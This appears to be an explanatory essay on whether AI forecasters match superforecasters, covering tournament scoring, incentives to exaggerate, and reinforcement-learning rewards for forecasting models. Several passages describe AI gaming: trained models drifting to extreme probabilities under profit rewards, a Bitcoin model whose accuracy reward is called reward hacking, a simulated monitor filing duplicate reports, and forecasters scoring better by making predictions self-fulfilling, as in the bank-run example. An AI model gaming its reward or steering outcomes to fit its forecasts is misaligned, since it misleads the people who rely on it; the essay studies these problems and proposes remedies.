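Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim that AI has reached parity with human forecasters. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch objects that the human forecasts are two years old and that newer models have answered none of the same questions. He wants a contest in which both sides have the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules, and says no leading AI company has accepted the invitation.

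Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. This matters to a client choosing between an AI and a superforecaster team. It is a weaker argument that the benchmark is unfair, because the AI systems also make a single forecast on each market question.

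A lead on market questions does not necessarily show better judgment about wars or elections. The Forecasting Research Institute values market questions because they often call for judgment about new, one-off events. But one of its examples asks whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can approach much like a dataset question.

Good Judgment's evidence that humans forecast better than AI is weak. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system that relied heavily on market prices did no better than the market. In September 2025, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market gave it a little over 90%, and the cut happened. At 92%, the market's Brier score would have been 0.006, barely worse than the superforecasters' score of 0.

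The institute concedes much of the criticism. It says its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, the results may change as more questions resolve, and they are more consistent with parity between AI and superforecasters than with an AI lead. It planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in fall 2026. These would address the objections about age and overlap, but not the one about teamwork unless the superforecasters also worked together.

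### Scoring people and bots on the same questions

The Metaculus Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. If three people say 90%, 70% and 50% and the answer is yes, their Peer scores are about +42, +4 and −46. The scores on a question add up to zero, so a positive score means only that a forecaster scored better than the average of the others on that question.

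Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores and counts a missed question as zero. Entrants who expect to beat the field therefore gain by answering every question, while weak forecasters can gain by skipping questions. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, FutureSearch's bot had an average score good enough for the top five but finished 41st because it answered only 51 of 297 questions. For leaderboards based on average scores, Metaculus adds imaginary questions with a score of zero until a forecaster has 40, so that a few lucky answers don't earn a high rank.

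Scores also depend on when forecasters answer. In most tournaments, the score on a question is an average over the whole period it is scheduled to stay open, with zero for the time before a forecaster's first answer. If the question settles early, the remaining days also count as zero. Without that rule, forecasters could exploit a question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. It can settle early only as yes, so they could say nearly 100% at first and lower the figure as the deadline approached. The bot tournament uses a simpler "spot" score, which counts only the forecast in place at one set moment.

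A badly designed participation rule can make a proper score improper. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a Brier score weighted by participation rate sometimes rewards forecasters for pushing accurate probabilities towards 0 or 1. It concludes that the Good Judgment Project's forecasters may have benefited from such a score but would probably have won without it. They beat other research teams by 35% to 72%, and their unearned advantage might have been 10% to 20%.

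### One forecaster or a team?

The spring 2026 tournament shows how much a ranking depends on which forecasters are compared. Metaculus had ten of its Pros, the site's top forecasters, answer 99 of the bots' questions, and hid the Pros' answers from the bots. It then combined the Pros' forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the tournament's other questions.

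The bot team finished 1.25 points per question behind the Pro team, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead and a one-sided p-value of 0.247. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20.03 points behind, with an interval from 11.41 to 28.63, so they almost certainly improved relative to the Pros.

The individual results look worse for the bots, because nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. GreeneiBot2, the best bot, averaged 20.5 points, while individual Pros' averages ranged from 18.6 to 25.3. Differences between neighbours in this ranking are well within the margin of error. Pros who reason alike also tend to be lucky on the same questions, so the fact that nine of them beat every bot is weaker evidence than it seems.

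Teams do better than most of their members because individual errors partly cancel. If the true probability is 0.7 and two people forecast 0.5 and 0.9, each person's error adds 0.04 to their expected Brier score, but the average of their forecasts is 0.7, which adds nothing. The best single bot was 4.5 points behind the Pro team, more than three times as far behind as the bot team.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post raised the same issue about ForecastBench, which had compared single models with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The objection was fair for GPT-4.5 but applies less to Cassi AI's system, which combines several models. Hatch adds that Metaculus Pros are not superforecasters in Good Judgment's sense, so near-parity with one group doesn't establish parity with the other.

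The Metaculus Cup is open to a much wider field. According to Metaculus, it runs three times a year, for four months each time. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and an AI from Preseen came third. By then the summer Cup was under way, and only two of the humans and two of the AIs from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. One of Preseen's bots was around 40th. Forecasters on the site gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who places high.

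### Why competing for first place rewards exaggeration

A forecaster who cares only about coming first can gain by misreporting, even if the underlying score is proper. Suppose 100 forecasters believe an event has a 70% chance, only the best Brier score wins a prize, and ties are broken at random. If everyone is honest, each has a 1% chance of winning. If one forecaster reports 100% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Their expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, but the prize depends only on rank. Reporting 71% would give the same chance of winning, unless another forecaster reported a higher number.

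*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when enough contestants share a belief, they all say 0 or 1 in equilibrium, in proportions close to the belief. If 100 contestants believe an event has a 70% chance, about 70 say 100% and 30 say 0%. If the event happens, the 70 draw lots for the prize, and otherwise the 30 do. Everyone has a 1% chance of winning and nobody can gain by switching, but the winner is just someone who guessed the right side. The theorem requires the number of contestants to be large compared with the number of possible combinations of answers, which doubles with each question, so it describes short contests better than benchmarks with hundreds of questions.

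Most forecasters presumably care about both their score and their rank. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model two people who forecast the same event and each want both a good score and a higher score than the other. They show that a forecaster with these goals should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

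An example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how little incentive a forecaster needs to exaggerate. One forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and the rival reports 0.9. The first forecaster expects to win 20% of the time by reporting 0.8, and 80% of the time by reporting slightly more than 0.9. Exaggerating worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.01, so the forecaster benefits from it if winning is worth more than about 0.017 points of Brier score.

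Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data-science site Kaggle. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he modelled both the games and what other people were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that honesty isn't always the best strategy, even over a long list of questions, contrary to what many people assume. A contestant who is far ahead should move towards the others' forecasts to protect the lead.

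Suppose one forecaster knows that each of 30 independent events has an 80% chance, while the rivals say 50% for all of them. If the forecaster says 80%, they lose when 11 or more events fail to happen, which has a 2.6% chance, but if they say 65%, they lose only when 13 or more fail, which has a 0.3% chance. With more questions, both chances shrink towards zero, so there is less to gain from hedging, but honesty still isn't the best strategy. However, Monroe and colleagues find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the events and the other's forecasts.

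Metaculus reduces the problem by dividing the prize money among forecasters instead of giving it all to the winner. Each forecaster's share is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and those with negative totals earn nothing. Squaring still rewards risk, because the expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance. For someone who averages 5 points per question with a standard deviation of 30, the variance makes up about 42% of the expected square over 50 questions and 11% over 300. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. That description fits a 300-question tournament better than the Cup.

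### Restoring honesty with a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly best. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible forecasts, so some false forecasts must lead to the same result as the honest one. Their solution is to choose the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and one question, a forecaster's chance of winning is

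1/n + (1/n) × (others' average Brier score − own Brier score).

Forecasters can't change the others' scores, so they maximise their chance of winning by minimising their own expected Brier score, which means being honest.

Paying everyone according to their scores also works. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) based each forecaster's payment on the difference between their score and the others' average score. The table applies all three rewards to the earlier example, in which the other 99 forecasters honestly say 70%. Payments are $100 per point of Brier score.

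| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning, best score wins | Chance of winning the lottery | Expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.21 | 1% | 1.00% | $0 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 70% | 0.99% | −$1 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 70% | 0.91% | −$9 |

By the same reasoning, the Peer score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. They have a reason when a prize or their reputation depends on finishing above someone else. An AI company that wants to announce that its system has passed the superforecasters has that incentive even without prize money.

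The lottery encourages honest forecasts but is poor at finding the best forecaster. With 100 entrants, a forecaster who is always right has at most a 2% chance of winning, even if the other 99 are always wrong. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose running a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%.

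The better forecaster's chance of winning the contest grows slowly with the number of questions. If one of two forecasters is better by 0.02 in expected Brier score, that forecaster has a 51% chance of winning each lottery and would need about 6,800 questions for a 95% chance of winning the contest. Comparing the two Brier scores directly would give the same chance of identifying the better forecaster after about 150 questions, if the true probabilities are near 0.5 and the forecasts differ by 0.15.

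The number of questions needed rises with the number of entrants. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, calculate how many are enough to pick a winner close to the best forecaster. With 100 forecasters, their formulas give about 440,000 questions for the lotteries to have a 95% chance of picking someone within 0.1 of the best forecaster's Brier score. Choosing the best score takes about 1,500 if the forecasters are honest. They also propose a compromise that needs fewer questions than the lotteries. It picks the winner at random, but each forecaster's chance of winning rises smoothly with their total score. A small change in one forecast then has little effect on who wins, so forecasters stay close to their true beliefs, and the number of questions grows with the number of entrants only about as fast as it would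 if everyone were honest.

Paying forecasters in proportion to their relative scores avoids this trade-off because the organiser doesn't have to pick a winner. But Witkowski and colleagues point out that a single large prize attracts more attention and is simpler to pay. A benchmark that offers no prizes could get most of the same benefit by publishing score differences with their margins of error and putting less emphasis on ranks.

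### What a ranking adds to a score

A comparison with people shows how good a Brier score of 0.10 is. If superforecasters would be expected to score about 0.08 on the same questions, a forecaster that scores 0.10 is good but not among the best. The comparison with the Pros also made it possible to measure the bots' progress between 2025 and 2026, even though the questions had changed.

People can also answer questions that nobody trades on, including the dataset questions that make up half of ForecastBench. The Metaculus tournament included questions with numerical answers, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. On 21 of these, the bot team beat the Pro team by an average of 3.5 points, while on 63 yes-or-no questions it was 2.5 points behind. Both samples are small, but they suggest that the bots were not equally weak at all kinds of forecasting in 2026.

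## What does a model learn when each grade is its training reward?

A developer who can grade forecasts automatically can also use the grades to train a model. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that receive high rewards. Over time, it moves towards whatever behaviour gets the highest average reward, whether or not the developer wanted that behaviour.

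Training normally uses questions that have settled, because waiting for outcomes takes weeks or months. The developer picks events from after the model's training data ends and shows the model only news from before a cutoff date. Under the most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times. Each attempt is written reasoning that ends in a probability, and the attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A program scores each attempt against the outcome and subtracts the group's average score. It then adjusts the model so that attempts above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

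Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.60, the model makes four attempts, and the reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better. The table shows each attempt's reward minus the group's average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | −0.115 | +0.185 | +0.005 |
| 0.60 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.015 |
| 0.70 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.005 |
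| 0.80 | +0.095 | −0.205 | −0.025 |

If the event happens, training strengthens the forecast of 0.80 the most, even though it is too high. The forecast of 0.60 scores best only when results are averaged over many similar questions, and its average lead over 0.50 and 0.70 is just 0.01. The model therefore needs thousands of questions to learn from outcomes.

### The best report under each reward

Suppose the market price is 0.50 and the true probability is still 0.60. The table compares three possible reports and shows which one maximises each expected reward.

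| Reward | Report 0.60 | Report 0.90 | Report 1 | Best report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score, sign flipped | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Log score | −0.67 | −0.98 | minus infinity | 0.60 |
| Brier score gap | +0.01 | −0.08 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| Profit on one contract | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 | anything above 0.50 |
| Profit on 2(p − q) contracts, deep market | $0.02 | $0.08 | $0.10 | 1 |
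| Log wealth with full Kelly bets | +0.02 | −0.29 | minus infinity | 0.60 |
| Profit against a Brier market maker | $0.01 | −$0.08 | −$0.15 | 0.60 |
| Chance of first place, if 99 rivals say 0.60 | 1% | 60% | 60% | anything above 0.60 |

Training on the gap between the model's score and the market's has the same effect as training on the model's score alone. The market's score is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average across those attempts.

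Profit on one contract depends only on which side of the price the forecast is on. If the price is 0.50 and every attempt in a group is above it, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The model may become good at choosing which side to bet on while its probabilities stop matching how often events happen.

Profit on 2(p − q) contracts is a worse training reward, although this is the proper betting rule that turns a more accurate forecast into an expected profit. That guarantee applies when someone makes a forecast first and then bets on it, but in training the model can change its forecast to get a bigger bet. Expected profit here is 0.2 × (p − 0.5), which is linear in p, so the most profitable report is always at one end of the range. In the profit decomposition, the divergence term rewards the model for moving its forecast away from the price.

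Price impact limits this. In the Brier version of Hanson's market maker, the price rises just fast enough to make 0.60 the best report. In an order book twice as deep, the best report is 0.70. At four times the depth it is 0.90, and at five times or more it is 1. So a model trained on simulated profits would learn different probabilities from the same events depending on the depth the simulator assumes.

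Rewarding log wealth also restores the incentive to report honestly, because by the Kelly identity log wealth rises and falls with the log score. A bid-ask spread weakens this incentive slightly, because all forecasts between the bid and the ask earn zero. It is simpler to train the model's forecasts on a proper score and have a separate program size the bets.

Like a tournament prize, a reward for finishing first has the fault of encouraging a model to be bolder than its rivals. GRPO also compares attempts with each other, but it uses differences in reward instead of ranks, so it doesn't add this incentive.

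### How a proper score can stop being proper

After subtracting the group's average, standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division keeps questions with widely spread rewards from dominating training. It does little harm in arithmetic, where a question has one right answer, but it matters a great deal in forecasting, where the standard deviation depends on how the event turned out.

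Suppose the true probability is 0.80 and the model's attempts are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. If the event happens, the Brier rewards run from −0.09 to −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.033. If it doesn't, they run from −0.81 to −0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.131. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the updates from a no about four times as much as those from a yes. Since a yes is also four times as common, it gets about 16 times as much total weight, and the model learns as if the event had a probability of 0.94.

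*AlphaBet* gives the general formula. Divide each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescale the results to add up to 1. For a binary question with attempts clustered tightly around p, the Brier and log scores both give a target of

p* × p / (p* × p + (1 − p*) × (1 − p)).

If p* is 0.60 and the model already forecasts 0.60, the target is 0.69. Once the model forecasts 0.69, the target is 0.77, and it keeps rising until it reaches 1. The reward is nominally a proper score, but the model ends up with the same forecast it would have learned from a profit reward in a deep market.

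Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They first trained a minimal model on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, using the log score as the reward. With the division, the model's forecast was 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below. The calibration error, which is the average distance between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it.

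They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both experiments, the share of questions on which the model favoured the right answer was almost the same either way, so a developer who checked only that share would have missed the difference in calibration.

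The remedy is to leave out the division. *AlphaBet* compared the two versions on real events and found that dividing made both the Brier and log scores worse, mostly by worsening calibration, whichever score was the reward. For questions with three or more possible answers, the formula implies that dividing can cause not only overconfidence but also flatter probabilities or a shift in probability from one answer to another.

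### Five proper rewards compared

The best evidence on the choice of score comes from Turtel and colleagues' 2026 comparison of scoring rules, which left out the division. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five proper rewards, changing only the reward between runs. Each run had 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight attempts per question. The 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. The model forecast them 7 to 90 days ahead using summaries of earlier news.

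Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which is the probability given to what happened divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability. The other two rewards, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), come from a family of scores that lets the designer choose the range of probabilities where errors matter most. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to probabilities around 12%, and Beta(8,8) to those around 50%.

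In the table, discrimination is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
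| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score significantly. A constant forecast at the test set's base rate of 28.5% would score 0.204. The untrained model already did somewhat better than that, and training roughly doubled its lead. The choice between Brier and log rewards mattered much less, with a difference of 0.0005.

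The table shows one training run per reward, and that small difference reversed when Turtel and colleagues ran the Brier and log rewards three times each. The mean Brier score was 0.1651 with the log reward and 0.1662 with the Brier reward, but runs that used the same reward differed by up to 0.0047. The log reward still gave better calibration on average, with a mean calibration error of 0.043 against 0.066, although its worst run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

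The poor result for Beta(8,8) fits its design. The reward is proper, but it puts about 1,300 times as much weight on a threshold of 50% as on one of 10%, so a model gains almost nothing by getting low probabilities right. Most of these questions settled as no, so many of the forecasts should have been low. The answers with this reward were also about seven times as long as those with the spherical score, so the runs didn't use equal amounts of computing power.

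Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much of each improvement came from less bias, more information and less random noise. The Brier reward led to more information and the log reward to less noise, and this difference held across the three runs. It could matter when combining forecasts, because averaging removes noise. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. These gains are small and come from one run each, on one model and one set of questions.

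### From better scores to simulated profits

None of those tests involved a market, but an earlier paper from the same company, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), compares a trained model with market prices. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, using the Brier score as the reward. They presented the questions in chronological order and only once each, because repeats would have let the model memorise the answers.

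With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or became nonsense. The researchers added penalties for such text and 100,000 machine-written training questions, which reduced both problems.

They tested the models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Their best system combined seven forecasts per question and used ReMax, a related algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

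In simulated trading, the system bought one contract per question on whichever side it favoured, at one cent above the quoted price. It made $52 on $433 of purchases, although it was much less accurate than the market. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

Luck alone probably doesn't explain the $52 profit, which would have a standard error of about $14 if the bets were independent. A bigger worry is that every model made money, including the untrained one. That could happen if the prompts included news from after the forecast date, or if some of the prices were out of date. The researchers had another model screen the news for leaks, but Lightning Rod Labs later acknowledged that even subtle leaks can distort a comparison with the market.

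The company then ran a test without this problem, on 251 Polymarket questions that were still open on 25 July 2025. Training had improved the Brier score of its new model, Foresight-32B, from 0.253 to 0.199, while the market scored 0.170. The company reports that Foresight-32B and OpenAI's o3 made money in simulated one-contract bets and that the other models it tested did not. The company was testing its own product over one month, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that a forecaster can score worse than the market and still have information the price lacks.

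*AlphaBet* helps show what a model learns from this training, because it trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news as well as to forecast. On questions with several possible answers, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, on the original scale that runs to 2. The researchers then gave the articles that each version had found to the same four models: the trained and untrained versions and two outside models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The four models' scores were only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained version's articles than with the untrained version's, and the two outside models gained the least. When both versions read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better, and it was still 0.035 better with no articles. So the model learned more about stating probabilities than about finding evidence. It remained well behind the crowd, with a log score about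 0.40 worse per forecast.

### Training on the market price

A market price is a less noisy target than a single outcome and is available before the question settles. Levy's 2025 Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (online June 2026), used prices from the 512 Polymarket markets with the highest trading volume. The reward for a forecast p was q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is the expected log score if the market price q is the true probability. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.66 to −0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62.

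This shows that the small model learned to predict prices better than Claude did, but not that it forecast events better. In the running example, the best report under this reward is the price, 0.50, even though the true probability is 0.60. A model that maximised this reward would never have a reason to trade. It could still be useful on questions without a market, but it would learn the market's mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, lists thin trading, herding and participants' errors among them. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that people could deliberately bias markets they expect developers to use for training.

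Levy argues that outcomes are too noisy for efficient training at this scale. One experiment used arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. A model rewarded for getting close to the answer solved about 75% of them. Levy then treated each answer as the percentage chance of an event and randomly replaced it with 100 or 0, as if the event had or hadn't happened. With this reward, the model solved about 65%, slightly less than one rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly. In another experiment, models trained on the outcomes of real events ended up forecasting 50% for every question.

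Both experiments used standard GRPO, which includes the division. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets this choice and says it weakens the results on outcome training. The two studies by Turtel and colleagues suggest that noise is a smaller obstacle than Levy thought, since their models improved after training on the outcomes of 7,000 to 10,000 questions.

### Training on direction or profit

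Rewarding a model for accuracy can also reduce its trading profit. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. The reward was 1 for the right category and 0 for a wrong one. Training made the model more accurate but lowered its return in simulated trading.

This can happen because the reward ignores the size of price movements. A trader who correctly predicts nine daily rises of 1% and then misses a 12% fall is right 90% of the time but loses about 4%. *The Losing Winner* describes the result as reward hacking, though the model did exactly what it was rewarded for. The study covers one small model and one asset, Bitcoin, so a few large price movements could account for the lower return.

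The same mismatch exists in prediction markets, where a trader can pick most of the winners and still lose money by overpaying for favourites.

Evidence on language models trained directly on profit is scarce, and most of it concerns shares. *Trading-R1* (2025) rewards a model for a share's performance relative to the market, minus trading costs, and uses an asymmetric penalty for calls in the wrong direction. Such a penalty builds an attitude to risk into the reward. For example, if a wrong call lost twice as much reward as a right call gained, the model should trade only when it is more than two-thirds sure. *FinSMART* (2026) uses a market-based reward to train a model that judges the sentiment of financial texts.

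In *Alpha-R1* (2025), the reward is the return after costs, calculated as in the final backtest. The model helps choose the signals used to pick shares, and a fixed rule then buys ten shares in equal amounts. The model therefore can't inflate its reward by betting more, as it can when the reward is based on 2(p − q) contracts.

None of these three studies shows what happens to a model's probabilities when its reward is profit on a prediction market. The conclusion that the probabilities would move to 0 or 1 in a deep market rests mainly on the algebra above.

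Profit also rewards skills other than forecasting. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that trading agents learn from a market's payoff rule as their reward, so a market that rewards speed produces fast agents. In the paper's simulation, a monitor collected evidence about how contracts should settle. When it was paid for each report instead of for new evidence, it filed the same information repeatedly, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. Similarly, a model trained on profit in thin markets could learn to look for out-of-date offers instead of learning about events.

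### When the forecast changes the event

All of the rewards so far assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If it can, both a proper score and profit give the model a reason to prefer one outcome. A model that forecasts 0.90 gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A trader with 1,000 Yes contracts receives $1,000 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Chen and colleagues recommend that exchanges refuse to list contracts that give traders a reason to cause the event.

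A forecaster can affect an event just by publishing a forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast honest if it equals the probability the forecaster expects the event to have once the forecast is public. Suppose publishing p gives an event a probability of 0.3 + 0.5p. The only honest forecast is 0.60, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60.

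The expected Brier score is then 0.30 − 0.1p, which is 0.24 for the honest forecast and 0.20 for a forecast of 1. A forecast of 1 raises the true probability to only 0.80, so it is too high by 0.20, but it still scores better because it makes the event easier to predict. The best report under the log score is less extreme, at about 0.82, which makes the true probability 0.71. With a market price of 0.50, the best report under Kelly betting is the same as under the log score, while profit on 2(p − q) contracts is highest for a forecast of 1, as with the Brier score.

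The error shrinks quickly as the influence gets weaker. If the probability is 0.48 + 0.2p, the honest forecast is still 0.60, and the best report under the Brier score is 0.63.

Measuring the forecaster against the market can add a further incentive to influence the event. At a price of 0.20, the market's Brier score is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. A forecaster who can make the event more likely therefore also worsens the market's expected score, which widens the gap between their scores.

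Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score avoids the basic problem in every case. In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest, because publishing any of them would make a run exactly that likely. But the forecast with the best (lowest) expected Brier score is 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely. Its expected score is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%, under which the bank would probably have survived.

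These examples are constructed, but people do respond to predictions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and two, after an AI had predicted their choice. When the AI predicted two boxes every time, its accuracy still rose over time because the participants changed their behaviour.

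Some forecasts are self-defeating instead. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, the true chance might be 20% after a high forecast and 80% after a low one, so no forecast would be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes forecasting the outcome given the variable through which the forecast affects it, such as the number of cars that take the road. The chance of a jam given 5,000 cars on the road doesn't depend on the forecast.

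Oesterheld and colleagues consider several other remedies. For binary questions, special scoring rules can bring the highest-scoring report as close to honesty as desired, but the stakes have to vary enormously across the probability range. No scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes. A market of many small traders also comes close to an honest forecast, since no trader alone can affect the event much.

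*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is the others' loss. If they all know equally well how a forecast will change the event, none can gain an advantage by influencing the event. In small experiments, models trained this way didn't learn to influence outcomes even when the environment rewarded it. A market price recorded before the forecast can't serve as the competing forecast, because it can't reflect the forecast's influence.

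Another remedy is to train the model as if its forecasts had no effect on the outcomes. In the first example, a model that starts at 0.50 sees the event happen 55% of the time and moves to 0.55. The event then happens 57.5% of the time, and the forecasts eventually settle at 0.60. In the bank example the model would also end up honest, but which of the two stable forecasts it reached would depend on where it started. It would settle at 10% if it started at 50%, and at 90% if it started at 70%.

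Training on settled questions treats outcomes as fixed, because the model's forecasts cannot change them. Forecasts might affect outcomes when training uses live questions, as in *FutureWorld* (2026), which rewards the model after the questions settle. Even then, GRPO compares every attempt at a question against the same outcome, so no attempt gets credit for causing it.

A developer can bring the incentive back without changing the training reward by releasing several versions of a model and keeping the one with the best live score or profit. If people act on the forecasts, this favours versions whose forecasts are self-fulfilling. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore proposes that developers never reward, rank or select a forecasting model by the effects of its published forecasts.
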